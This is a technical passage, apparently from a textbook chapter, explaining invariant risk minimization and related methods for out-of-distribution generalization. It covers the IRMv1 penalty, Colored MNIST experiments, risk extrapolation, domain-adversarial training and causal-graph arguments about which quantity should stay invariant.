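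Arjovsky gives a simple bound on the risk of such a predictor. Suppose that the loss never exceeds $C$, that the expected training loss is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}}$ at every value of $\Phi(X)$, and that the probability of any event involving $Y$, given $\Phi(X)$, differs by at most $\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$ between environments. The risk in every environment is then at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}} + C\,\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$. If the loss is the error rate, $C$ is 1, so a classifier that errs at most 25% of the time in training at each feature value, with label probabilities that vary by at most 5 percentage points between environments, will err at most 30% of the time in a new environment. The bound assumes approximate invariance across all the environments where people will use the predictor, but IRM can enforce it only across the training environments.

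The optimisation problem has two levels. Checking the constraint for a single $\Phi$ requires training a final predictor to its optimum in every environment, and doing so again whenever $\Phi$ changes. This is impractical for a large network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive an approximation called IRMv1.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The derivation starts by replacing the constraint with a penalty. The new objective is

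$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e) \right],$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and the number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much a violation costs. Training a network by gradient descent requires a $\mathbb{D}$ that varies smoothly with $w$ and $\Phi$.

When $w$ is linear and the loss is squared error, the optimal final predictor in each environment has a formula:

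$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right].$$

An obvious penalty is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. To see why it fails, take $\Phi(X) = (X_1, cX_2)$ and $w = (1, 0)$ in the running example. The prediction is $X_1$ for every $c$, but $w$ is optimal only at $c = 0$, where the representation discards the effect. For any other $c$, the optimal final predictor is

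$$w^e_\Phi = \left(\frac{1}{s+1},\; \frac{s}{c\,(s+1)}\right).$$

The second coefficient grows without limit as $c$ shrinks, because a regression compensates for a feature's small scale with a large weight. At $s = 10$, the squared distance is 1.65 for $c = 1$, about 83 for $c = 0.1$ and about 8,265 for $c = 0.01$, but zero at $c = 0$. Gradient descent on this penalty would increase $c$ and move away from the representation we want. Strong regularisation of the regression doesn't solve the problem.

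The matrix inverse causes the trouble, and one can avoid it by using the normal equations, the conditions that a least-squares solution satisfies. They require the average product of each feature with the prediction error to be zero. Arjovsky and colleagues penalise the amount by which $w$ violates them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

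This is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $s^2c^2$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c = 0$.

Training could reduce the new penalty to almost nothing without making the predictor any more invariant, because halving every feature and doubling $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but divides $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ by four. Fixing $w$ and training only $\Phi$ prevents this. It loses no generality, because a suitable change to $\Phi$ can compensate for replacing one non-zero linear $w$ with another.

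If any non-zero $w$ will do, one can choose $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which ignores every feature except the first. The representation can then output a single number, with $w$ fixed at the scalar 1. It may seem that such a $w$ could not test much, but Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it is enough for linear predictors. Let $v$ be the vector of weights that the whole predictor puts on the inputs, and let the risks be convex and differentiable. Then $v$ is an invariant predictor for some linear representation if and only if

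$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The condition means that multiplying the whole predictor by a constant cannot reduce its risk in any environment. To prove that the condition is necessary, write $v = \Phi^\top w$. If $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in environment $e$, the gradient with respect to $w$, $\Phi \nabla R^e(v)$, is zero, so $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = w^\top \Phi \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. To prove that it is sufficient, choose a $\Phi$ that keeps $v$ and discards all the directions $\nabla R^e(v)$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is then zero in every environment, so the same $w$ is optimal everywhere.

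The last step extends the penalty to other losses by writing it as a derivative of the risk with respect to the fixed $w$:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

This is IRMv1. $\Phi$ is the entire predictor, possibly a deep network, and $w$ is a fixed dummy multiplier. For squared error the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)(\Phi(X) - Y)]$, so its square is four times $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$, and the factor of four can be absorbed into $\lambda$. For a binary label under cross-entropy, the network outputs a score that the logistic function $\sigma$ converts into a probability, and the derivative is $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)(\sigma(\Phi(X)) - Y)]$. This derivative is zero when making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss. With more than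 two classes, the same multiplier applies to all the scores.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

In practice, each training step uses a small random batch of examples, and squaring the batch's average gradient gives a biased estimate of the true squared gradient. If the gradient for a single example has variance $\tau^2$, the expected square of the average over $b$ examples is the true squared gradient plus $\tau^2/b$. The estimate would therefore be positive on average even for a perfectly invariant predictor.

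IRMv1 avoids this bias by using two independent batches from the same environment. Let $g_k$ be the derivative for example $k$ in one batch and $g'_k$ the derivative for example $k$ in the other. The estimate is

$$\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b} g_k\right)\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b} g'_k\right).$$

The sample code from Arjovsky and colleagues splits shuffled data into two halves by taking alternate examples, then multiplies the average gradients of the halves. Because the two averages are independent, their product equals the square of the expected gradient on average, although a single estimate can be negative.

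### How λ trades error against invariance

At $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ERM with equal weight on each environment. Increasing $\lambda$ makes the training accept more error in exchange for a smaller penalty. The running example shows how much error, using the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$. The derivative in the penalty is

$$2b^2 - 2s\left[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\right].$$

For this to be zero at both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, the bracket must be zero, so $b$ must be zero. That leaves $a(1-a) = 0$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. The only predictors with no penalty are the one that always returns zero ($a = 0$) and the causal one ($a = 1$).

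The pooled least-squares predictor has $a = 0.0625$ and $b = 0.9375$. Its derivative is 0.586 in one environment and −0.586 in the other, since scaling the predictor down would help in the first and scaling it up would help in the second. The two squares add up to about 0.69. Its summed risk is 1.875, against 30 for the causal predictor, which has no penalty. The causal predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if

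$$\lambda > \frac{30 - 1.875}{0.687} \approx 41.$$

Even then, the causal predictor does not minimise the objective. At $\lambda = 41$, the objective is about 30 for both the causal and pooled predictors, but 10.7 for a compromise between them. The table shows the best weights at several values of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on the cause, $a$ | Weight on the effect, $b$ | Summed training risk |
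|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| 41 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 18.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 26.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 28.5 |
| Limit as $\lambda \to \infty$ | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The weight on the effect falls slowly as $\lambda$ grows and never reaches zero at a finite $\lambda$. Starting from the causal predictor, a small weight $b$ on the effect lowers the summed risk by about $60b$. With a slight adjustment to $a$, it raises the penalty only in proportion to $b^4$, which is far smaller when $b$ is small. At any finite $\lambda$, giving the effect some weight therefore lowers the training objective. Arjovsky and colleagues claim only that, for a linear $w$, the solutions approach those of the original IRM problem as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

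The remaining weight matters if interventions on $X_2$ can be arbitrarily strong. In a valid environment that fixes $X_2$ at $10^6$, the predictor trained with $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ would be wrong by about 26,000. Its worst-case risk over all environments is still infinite, like the pooled predictor's, although it tolerates much larger shifts.

A very large $\lambda$ also makes the result depend on where training starts. The predictor that always returns zero also has no penalty, and at $\lambda = 100{,}000$ the objective in this example has a local minimum near it, where gradient descent could stop. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is not convex and that training is sensitive to its starting point. Their sample code multiplies the risk, but not the penalty, by $10^{-5}$, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 100{,}000$. Their main code starts with no penalty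 and then jumps to a high value, according to *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation. Its developer thinks that starting with what is effectively ERM is important, and asked readers for settings that would make training stable.

### Simulated linear data

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of the running example, with ten causes and ten effects of the target. They drew 1,000 examples from each of three environments, indexed by $e = 0.2$, 2 and 5, and used the last one to choose $\lambda$. They made eight versions of the problem by combining three choices:

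- The method received either the original variables or a scrambled version, in which an orthogonal matrix mixed causes and effects together.
- A ten-dimensional hidden variable either influenced the causes, the target and the effects, or was absent.
- The environments differed in the noise of either the target or its effects.

The researchers undid any scrambling and compared the estimated weights with the true ones. They measured the squared error in the weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. They report that IRM gave the most accurate weights in all eight versions and was orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM in most of them. ICP rejected most of the inputs, so it put little weight on the effects but made large errors on the causes.

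The comparison with ICP is less informative than the one with ERM, because seven of the eight versions break at least one of ICP's assumptions by scrambling the inputs, adding a hidden variable or varying the target's noise. The experiment still shows the benefit of replacing accept-or-reject tests with a smooth objective. If the data are only approximately invariant, ICP may reject every set and return nothing, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to return an approximately invariant predictor. The versions with a hidden variable support this expectation, since they also violate the assumptions of IRM's own theory.

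### Colored MNIST

The second experiment tested whether IRM could train a neural network to ignore a spurious feature in images. Arjovsky and colleagues made a dataset called Colored MNIST from the handwritten digits of MNIST as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
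3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but switch it with probability $p^e$.

The probability $p^e$ is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other. In the test environment it is 0.9, so colour and label usually disagree. The colour is an effect of the label, and changing $p^e$ is an intervention on the colour. The next table gives the probability that the final label is 1 given various facts about the image, assuming both labels are equally common.

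| What is known about the image | Training, $p^e = 0.2$ | Training, $p^e = 0.1$ | Test, $p^e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The image is red | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The image is red and the digit is 0 to 4 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Colour is the better predictor in both training environments, but only the digit has a constant relation to the label. Unlimited data might fix ERM's failure on the photographs of cows, but it would not do so here, because the same red image of a 3 has different label probabilities in each environment.

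The researchers trained small fully connected networks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

A predictor that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy, because a quarter of the labels are wrong for their digit and the shape doesn't show which ones. A predictor could reach 90% in the test environment by reversing the colour rule, but the training data give no reason to do so.

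ERM's test accuracy is far below chance because the network mostly follows colour. A rule that used only colour would be right 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. If the training environments are equally large, this rule's training accuracy is 85%. Using the digit as well cannot raise accuracy on new images from the same environments, because colour is more reliable whenever the two conflict. ERM's extra 2.4 points in training must therefore come from memorising individual images. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is slightly above 10%, which suggests that the network followed the digit instead of the colour in roughly one in nine of the test images where the two conflicted.

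IRM's training accuracy is 16.6 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy is 49.8 points higher. It is still about six points behind the greyscale network on the test, which cannot use colour. The greyscale network's accuracy also drops by only half a point between training and test, compared with 3.9 points for IRM, so the IRM network probably still uses colour a little. A plot of the label's probability against the network's score supports this, because the curves for the different environments are closer together for IRM than for ERM but still separate at extreme scores. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there are too few images with extreme scores to estimate the differences between environments accurately.

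The size of the gain depends on the test environment. A rule based on colour is right with probability $1 - p^e$ and a rule based on the digit is right 75% of the time, so colour is the better predictor when $p^e$ is below 0.25. At $p^e = 0.9$, the correlation between colour and label has reversed, and the colour rule is right only 10% of the time. Colored MNIST shows that IRM can remove a spurious feature when its correlation with the label differs between training environments, but not that real data contain shifts this strong.

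Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) and obtained a similar average with much more variation. Over ten runs, IRM had a mean test accuracy of 62.75% with a standard deviation of 9.59 points, compared with 2.5 points in the original. ERM reached 84.88% accuracy in training and 10.45% on the test, almost exactly what a classifier using only colour would get. Minimising the larger of the two training risks gave a test accuracy of 15.24%, which fits the earlier argument that this method merely reweights the training environments.

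### Nonlinear final predictors

IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the output would reduce the risk, which for linear predictors is enough to establish invariance in the sense of the theorem. The original definition lets $w$ be any function. Restricting $w$ need not limit the predictors that can be learned, since a flexible $\Phi$ can include any nonlinear function that $w$ would have applied, but it weakens the test for invariance. For example, $\Phi = 0$ has no penalty, because no multiplier can improve a prediction of zero. But if the average of $Y$ is 3 in one environment and 5 in another, the best constant prediction differs between them, so $\Phi = 0$ violates the constraint with an unrestricted $w$. The risk term in IRMv1 would normally steer training away from such a poor predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other non-invariant predictors could have both low risk and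 a low penalty.

Extending the gradient penalty to a nonlinear $w$ is difficult. A zero gradient guarantees that $w$ is optimal only if the risk is convex in the parameters of $w$. This holds for a linear $w$ with squared error or cross-entropy, but generally not for a neural network, where the gradient can also vanish at points far from optimal. Arjovsky called designing a suitable method "a completely open research problem".

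Ahuja and colleagues proposed a solution based on game theory. Each environment has its own classifier $w^e$, and predictions in every environment use the average of all the classifiers. The algorithm updates the classifiers in turn, each time changing $w^e$ to reduce the risk of the average in environment $e$. The classifiers are at a Nash equilibrium when no change to a single classifier can reduce the risk of the average in that classifier's environment.

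At an equilibrium, the average is an invariant predictor. If some $w'$ had lower risk than the average in environment $e$, then with $m$ environments, replacing $w^e$ with $m w'$ minus the sum of the other classifiers would make the average equal to $w'$. This would lower the risk in environment $e$ and contradict the equilibrium. The argument requires only that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, so it covers many nonlinear classes as well as linear ones.

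In the experiments, the game's results varied less than IRMv1's but were not always better. On Colored MNIST, a version that applied the classifiers directly to the images reached 59.91% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.69 points, while a version that also learned a representation reached only 49.06%. On a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the version with a learned representation did best, with 70.19%, compared with 55.25% for IRMv1.

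These figures depend partly on when training stopped. The accuracy oscillated as the updates alternated between environments, and Ahuja and colleagues stopped when training accuracy was low and the predictions had little correlation with colour. They chose the accuracy threshold for stopping by inspecting the training curve. The oscillation is unsurprising in the version without a learned representation. The classifiers receive both digit and colour, and the probability of the label given both differs between the training environments. If the classifiers can be any function, no single one is optimal in both environments, so the game has no equilibrium.

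### What the theory did not cover

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear representations, invariance across enough sufficiently varied training environments extends to all environments. They could not prove a comparable result for nonlinear representations, although learning such representations is the reason for using IRM on images, because they could not show that each additional environment normally rules out some of the remaining false solutions. Arjovsky later stated a nonlinear theorem that assumes this property, and called the theorem "mostly illustrative".

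His thesis does prove that, for problems built like Colored MNIST, two training environments are almost always enough to force a representation to discard the colour. But the proof requires the full condition that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ is the same in both environments. IRMv1 enforces only the weaker condition that no rescaling of the output would lower the loss, so the theorem does not explain the network's test accuracy of 66.9%.

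## Which quantity is held constant across environments

IRM requires the average of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ to be the same in every environment. Researchers also call several other methods invariant, but these hold different quantities constant. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, sort the methods into families and point out that their requirements often contradict one another. This section distinguishes five quantities.

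| What stays constant | In symbols | A method that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of the features | $P^e(\Phi)$ | Domain-adversarial training |
| The distribution of the features within each class | $P^e(\Phi \mid Y)$ | Conditional matching |
| The average target for given features | $\mathbb{E}^e[Y \mid \Phi]$ | IRM |
| The full distribution of the target for given features | $P^e(Y \mid \Phi)$ | ICP and other tests or penalties based on conditional independence |
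| The risk of the predictor | $R^e(w \circ \Phi)$ | Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) |

In the running example, the cause $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance $s$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The noise in the effect $X_2$ has variance 1 in both environments.

| Quantity | Using the cause, $\Phi = X_1$ | Using the effect, $\Phi = X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $P(\Phi)$ | Changes: variance 10, then 20 | Changes: variance 21, then 41 |
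| $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ | Changes: variance 5, then 10 | Constant |
| $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi]$ | Constant: $X_1$ | Changes: $0.952X_2$, then $0.976X_2$ |
| $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ | Changes: variance 10, then 20 | Changes |
| Risk of predicting $\Phi$ itself | Changes: 10, then 20 | Constant: 1 |

On the same data, IRM selects the cause, whereas conditional matching and V-REx select the effect. Exact matching of $P(\Phi)$ or $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ rules out both variables. Neither training environment disturbs $X_2$, but if a future environment does, only the cause is a safe predictor.

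When the label is 0 or 1, its average is the probability that it is 1, so the conditions on $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi]$ and $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ coincide. IRM's tolerance for changing noise therefore doesn't carry over to binary classification. If 25% of the labels in Colored MNIST were flipped in one environment and 15% in the other, the probability of label 1 for the digits 5 to 9 would be 0.75 in the first and 0.85 in the second, so the digit's shape would violate IRM's condition.

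### Matching the features

Ganin and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train a representation from which a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell where an example came from. Let $D(\Phi(X))$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an example belongs to environment 1. With two environments, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \max_{D}\; R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \left( \mathbb{E}_{1}[\log D(\Phi(X))] + \mathbb{E}_{2}[\log (1 - D(\Phi(X)))] \right).$$

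Training adjusts the discriminator $D$ to make the bracket large and the representation $\Phi$ to make it small. If the features have the same distribution in both environments, the discriminator's best strategy is to output 1/2 for every input. The method comes from domain adaptation, where environment 2 has no labels, so $R$ uses only the labels from environment 1.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) trains all the parts together with ordinary gradient descent by placing a gradient reversal layer between the representation and the discriminator. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. Without the reversal, training would make the features of the two environments as different as possible, because that helps the discriminator.

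Matching $P(\Phi)$ across environments can discard a true cause. If age raises the risk of a disease and one hospital has older patients, a representation with the same distribution in both hospitals cannot contain age. In the running example, every non-zero linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a larger variance at $s = 20$ than at $s = 10$, so the only linear representation that matches exactly is zero.

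*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) notes that the method also fails when the label's frequency changes between environments. If 10% of patients have the disease in one hospital and 30% in another, a perfect classifier would label 10% of patients positive in the first and 30% in the second. A classifier that uses matched features must label the same share positive in both, so its error rate averaged over the two hospitals is at least 10%, whatever that share is.

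Conditional matching avoids this problem by comparing the hospitals' features among patients with the disease, and separately among those without it. The comparison can use a discriminator for each class or a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that is zero only if they are equal. This keeps features that the target produces in the same way everywhere, such as $X_2$. It still rejects causes such as age, because patients with the disease also tend to be older in the hospital with older patients.

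### Making the risks equal

Krueger and colleagues ignore the distribution of the features and compare the risks directly. V-REx adds a penalty on the variance of the $m$ training risks:

$$\min_f\; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\right).$$

At $\lambda = 0$, V-REx is ERM with equal weight on each environment. A large $\lambda$ can increase the risk in the easier environments, because that is one way to equalise the risks. On Colored MNIST, the penalty favours predicting from the digit, because this gives an error of 25% in both training environments, while predicting from colour gives 20% in one and 10% in the other. With the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, close to IRM's 66.9%.

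The word "extrapolation" comes from a related method, MM-REx, which extends group DRO by allowing negative weights on the training risks, down to a chosen limit, while the weights still sum to 1. For the colour rule, a weight of 2 on the 20% error and −1 on the 10% error gives 30%, which is the rule's error when colour and label disagree 30% of the time. Weights of 8 and −7 give 90%, the rule's error in the test environment. The same calculation works for every predictor because the distribution of the data changes linearly with the rate of disagreement. Extrapolating in the other direction can imply negative probabilities, so some extrapolated risks do not correspond to any possible environment.

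Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks identify the causes in a linear SEM if the environments fix each input at three different values. Interventions on $X_2$ in the running example show where the number three comes from. If an experimenter fixes $X_2$ at $x$, the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has risk

$$(1-a)^2 s + s + b^2x^2.$$

The values $x = 5$ and $x = -5$ give the same risk for any $b$, so two interventions might not show whether $b$ is zero. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so if a third value of $x$ also gives the same risk, $b$ must be zero.

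The proof assumes that the noise in $Y$ does not change. When noise levels do change, equal risks can point to the cause, the effect or a mixture. Let $X_1$ have variance $s_1$, the noise in $Y$ variance $s_Y$ and the noise in $X_2$ variance $v$. The risk is then

$$R(a,b) = s_1(1-a-b)^2 + s_Y(1-b)^2 + v\,b^2.$$

If one variance differs between environments, the risks are equal only when the term containing that variance is zero. The next table gives the lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risks across environments, when the variances that don't change are $s_1 = s_Y = 10$ and $v = 1$.

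| What differs between environments | Requirement for equal risks | Best equal-risk predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The variance of $X_1$ | $a + b = 1$ | $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$ |
| The noise in $Y$ | $b = 1$ | $X_2$, the effect |
| Both together, as in the running example | $a = 0$, $b = 1$ | $X_2$, the effect |
| The noise in $X_2$ | $b = 0$ | $X_1$, the cause |

In the running example, predicting from the effect gives a summed training risk of 2, only slightly above the 1.875 of pooled least squares, so V-REx adds little training risk by choosing it. But if a later laboratory's test has noise of variance 100, this predictor's risk there is 100. Subtracting the target's own noise level from each risk would make the cause acceptable to V-REx, though estimating that noise requires already having the right predictor.

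Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx did poorly on Arjovsky and colleagues' simulated linear problems when the target's noise varied across environments, because the penalty cannot distinguish a badly fitted environment from one that is hard to predict.

"Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" also reports that V-REx outperforms IRM when both the input distribution and the relation between colour and label shift. It tests the methods on three harder versions of Colored MNIST, in which the mix of classes, digits or shades varies between environments. In a search over 340 settings for each version at a severe level of imbalance, IRM never beat chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials respectively, so it did better than IRM but was still unreliable.

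In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) object that V-REx's variance penalty had little theory behind it. They modify the penalty slightly and argue theoretically that the new version leads to a robust predictor.

### What the causal graph implies

Wang and Veitch start from the causes of the input and ask which of these conditions should hold. One of their examples is a system that screens photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes at 11 clinics in Thailand. Influences $Z$ such as lighting, ageing cameras and the use of eye drops affect the photograph but not the disease. If staff leave the lights on more often for patients with poor sight, the lighting predicts the disease, and the strength of this link can differ between clinics.

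Wang and Veitch model a shift between environments by holding every causal relation fixed and changing only the distribution of an unmeasured variable $U$, which influences both $Y$ and $Z$. They seek a representation that would not change if $Z$ changed. They prove that the possible causal graphs fall into three families, each of which implies a different condition on such a representation.

| Family of graphs | Example | Implied condition |
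|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: $Y$ causes the useful part of $X$ | Disease and retinal photograph | $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ is constant |
| Confounded descendant: the useful part of $X$ causes $Y$, and $U$ reaches $Y$ only through it | Disease risk from tests that reflect both causes and effects of the disease | $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ is constant |
| Confounded outcome: the useful part of $X$ causes $Y$, and $U$ also influences $Y$ directly | Whether readers find a product review helpful | $P(\Phi)$ is constant |

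Each condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a representation can satisfy it by accident. Enforcing the condition for the wrong causal graph can increase the representation's dependence on $Z$. IRM fits the confounded-descendant family, where it imposes a weaker form of the condition in the table.

Even the right representation does not guarantee good predictions in a new environment. In the confounded-descendant case, a single predictor is optimal everywhere. In the anti-causal case, the best predictor depends on how common each label is, but the damage from using an old one is limited. If a predictor $f$ uses the invariant features, its risk in a new environment $e'$ is

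$$R^{e'}(f) = \mathbb{E}^{e}\left[\frac{P^{e'}(Y)}{P^{e}(Y)}\,\ell(f(X), Y)\right].$$

If the disease becomes twice as common, errors on patients who have it count twice as much, and nothing else gets worse. The confounded-outcome case has no general guarantee, because the environment can change how the same features relate to the label.

### When the label's frequency changes

To test the theory, Wang and Veitch reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs that are each +1 or −1. In the anti-causal version, $X_1$ stands for the digit's shape and matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. $X_2$ stands for the colour and matches the label 80% to 95% of the time in the training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. The share of positive labels in the four training environments is 10%, 90%, 30% and 70%.

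This makes the shape's relation to the label unstable in IRM's sense. When $X_1 = +1$, the label is positive with probability 0.25 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, because positive labels are rare in the first and common in the second. As expected, IRMv1 failed to discard the colour. Its predictor output +1 only if both inputs were +1, which would be right 42.5% of the time in the test environment, where the two labels are equally common.

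The solution was to weight each example by $P^0(Y)/P^e(Y)$, where $P^0$ is a fixed reference distribution, so that every environment had the same label frequencies. The predictor then relied on $X_1$ and reached the best possible accuracy of 75%.

In the other version, $X_1$ causes the label and its distribution varies. Ordinary IRMv1 found the right predictor, but the weighted version returned zero for every input. In every environment, 75% of the cases with $X_1 = +1$ have a positive label before weighting. After weighting, the share is 87.5% where $X_1 = +1$ is rare and 56% where it is common, so the relation is no longer stable. Practitioners often balance the labels when they use IRM and don't always report it, so they may be changing the causal assumption without noticing.

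If the label's frequency does not vary across environments, both directions of causation can produce the same two-input data, and both versions of IRM work. This is why Wang and Veitch can call Colored MNIST anti-causal even though its makers computed the label from the digit.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, had earlier linked the causal graph to the choice of penalty for data from a single environment in which $Z$ is measured. They write $X(z)$ for the input that would have occurred if $Z$ had been $z$. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

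$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For example, suppose $f$ predicts whether readers will find a shoe review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should then not alter the prediction. Nobody observes the same review with both sentiments, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that one can check in ordinary data:

- If $Y$ causes $X$, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ given $Y$.
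- If $X$ causes $Y$ and a hidden common cause links $Y$ with $Z$, the prediction must be independent of $Z$.
- If $X$ causes $Y$ and the link comes only from how people selected the data, the prediction must again be independent of $Z$ given $Y$, provided that $Z$ tells us nothing else useful about $Y$.

The right penalty therefore depends on why the spurious correlation exists as well as on the direction of causation, and datasets rarely record the reason for the correlation.

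Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with MMD penalties for the two kinds of independence. In one anti-causal test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that the words carried information about $Z$, which was correlated with the review score. They then switched the altered words and counted how often the predicted score changed. The conditional penalty reduced these changes to 1.4% of reviews. The unconditional penalty reduced them to 2.8% at best, and it lowered accuracy when it was strong.

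With natural review data, the unconditional penalty made an anti-causal model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without any penalty. The researchers knew the graph in these tests because they built or chose the datasets to fit it. The results are good evidence that the wrong penalty can do harm, but they don't show that people can identify the right one in practice.

Counterfactual invariance can also require a predictor to ignore useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor unaffected by any change in enthusiasm has to ignore this extra detail, even if it helps readers in every environment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk only under further conditions, including that no such useful information exists.

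### Whether the label causes the image

Choosing the condition for image recognition requires a view on how images and labels arise. Researchers disagree about this for digit recognition. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) takes the anti-causal view that the writer's choice of digit causes the image.

As Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, evidence for this view comes from semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a small labelled set. The argument assumes that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that produces its effect. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) explains that if $X$ causes $Y$, then $P(X)$ carries no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, so unlabelled inputs should not help. If $Y$ causes $X$, each label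 produces its own cluster of inputs, and unlabelled data can show where the clusters are. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a review of published benchmarks was consistent with this prediction. Unlabelled images usually improve image classifiers.

In a dialogue in the IRM paper, Arjovsky and colleagues argue the opposite, that a network trained on human annotations predicts an effect (the label) from its cause (the image). The success of semi-supervised learning is consistent with this. The writer's intention can produce clusters of images, and annotators who recognise the intention will label by cluster, so unlabelled images would help even though each image caused its label.

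If the image causes the label, $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same as long as annotators follow the same conventions, and a change in the photographs is a covariate shift. The optimal predictor based on the whole image then satisfies IRM's condition, so IRM has no advantage over ERM given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Any benefit must come from how IRM affects the features a network learns from limited data.

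If the label causes the image, $P(X \mid Y)$ is the stable quantity, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P^e(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P^e(Y)}{P^e(X)}.$$

A change in the label's frequency now changes $P(Y \mid X)$, but mostly for ambiguous images. Suppose a scrawl is four times as likely to come from someone writing a 1 as from someone writing a 7. If the two digits are equally common, the probability that it is a 1 is 80%. If only one in ten digits is a 1, the probability is 31%. For a clear image that is 10,000 times as likely to come from a 1, the same change leaves the probability above 99.9%. The dispute therefore matters for X-rays on which disease is hard to see, but very little for clear photographs of cows.

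The argument is different if $\Phi$ keeps only part of the image, such as the background colour. The relation between that colour and the label "cow" varies across environments on either view, because the colour alone does not determine what the animal is.

### When nobody knows the graph, or no representation is invariant

Data augmentation can sometimes avoid the need to choose between conditions. If someone can alter each photograph to show every possible lighting level while leaving the signs of disease intact, training the representation to ignore the alterations works for all three of Wang and Veitch's families. This requires knowing what to vary and how, since changing a bird's colour, for example, may turn it into a different species.

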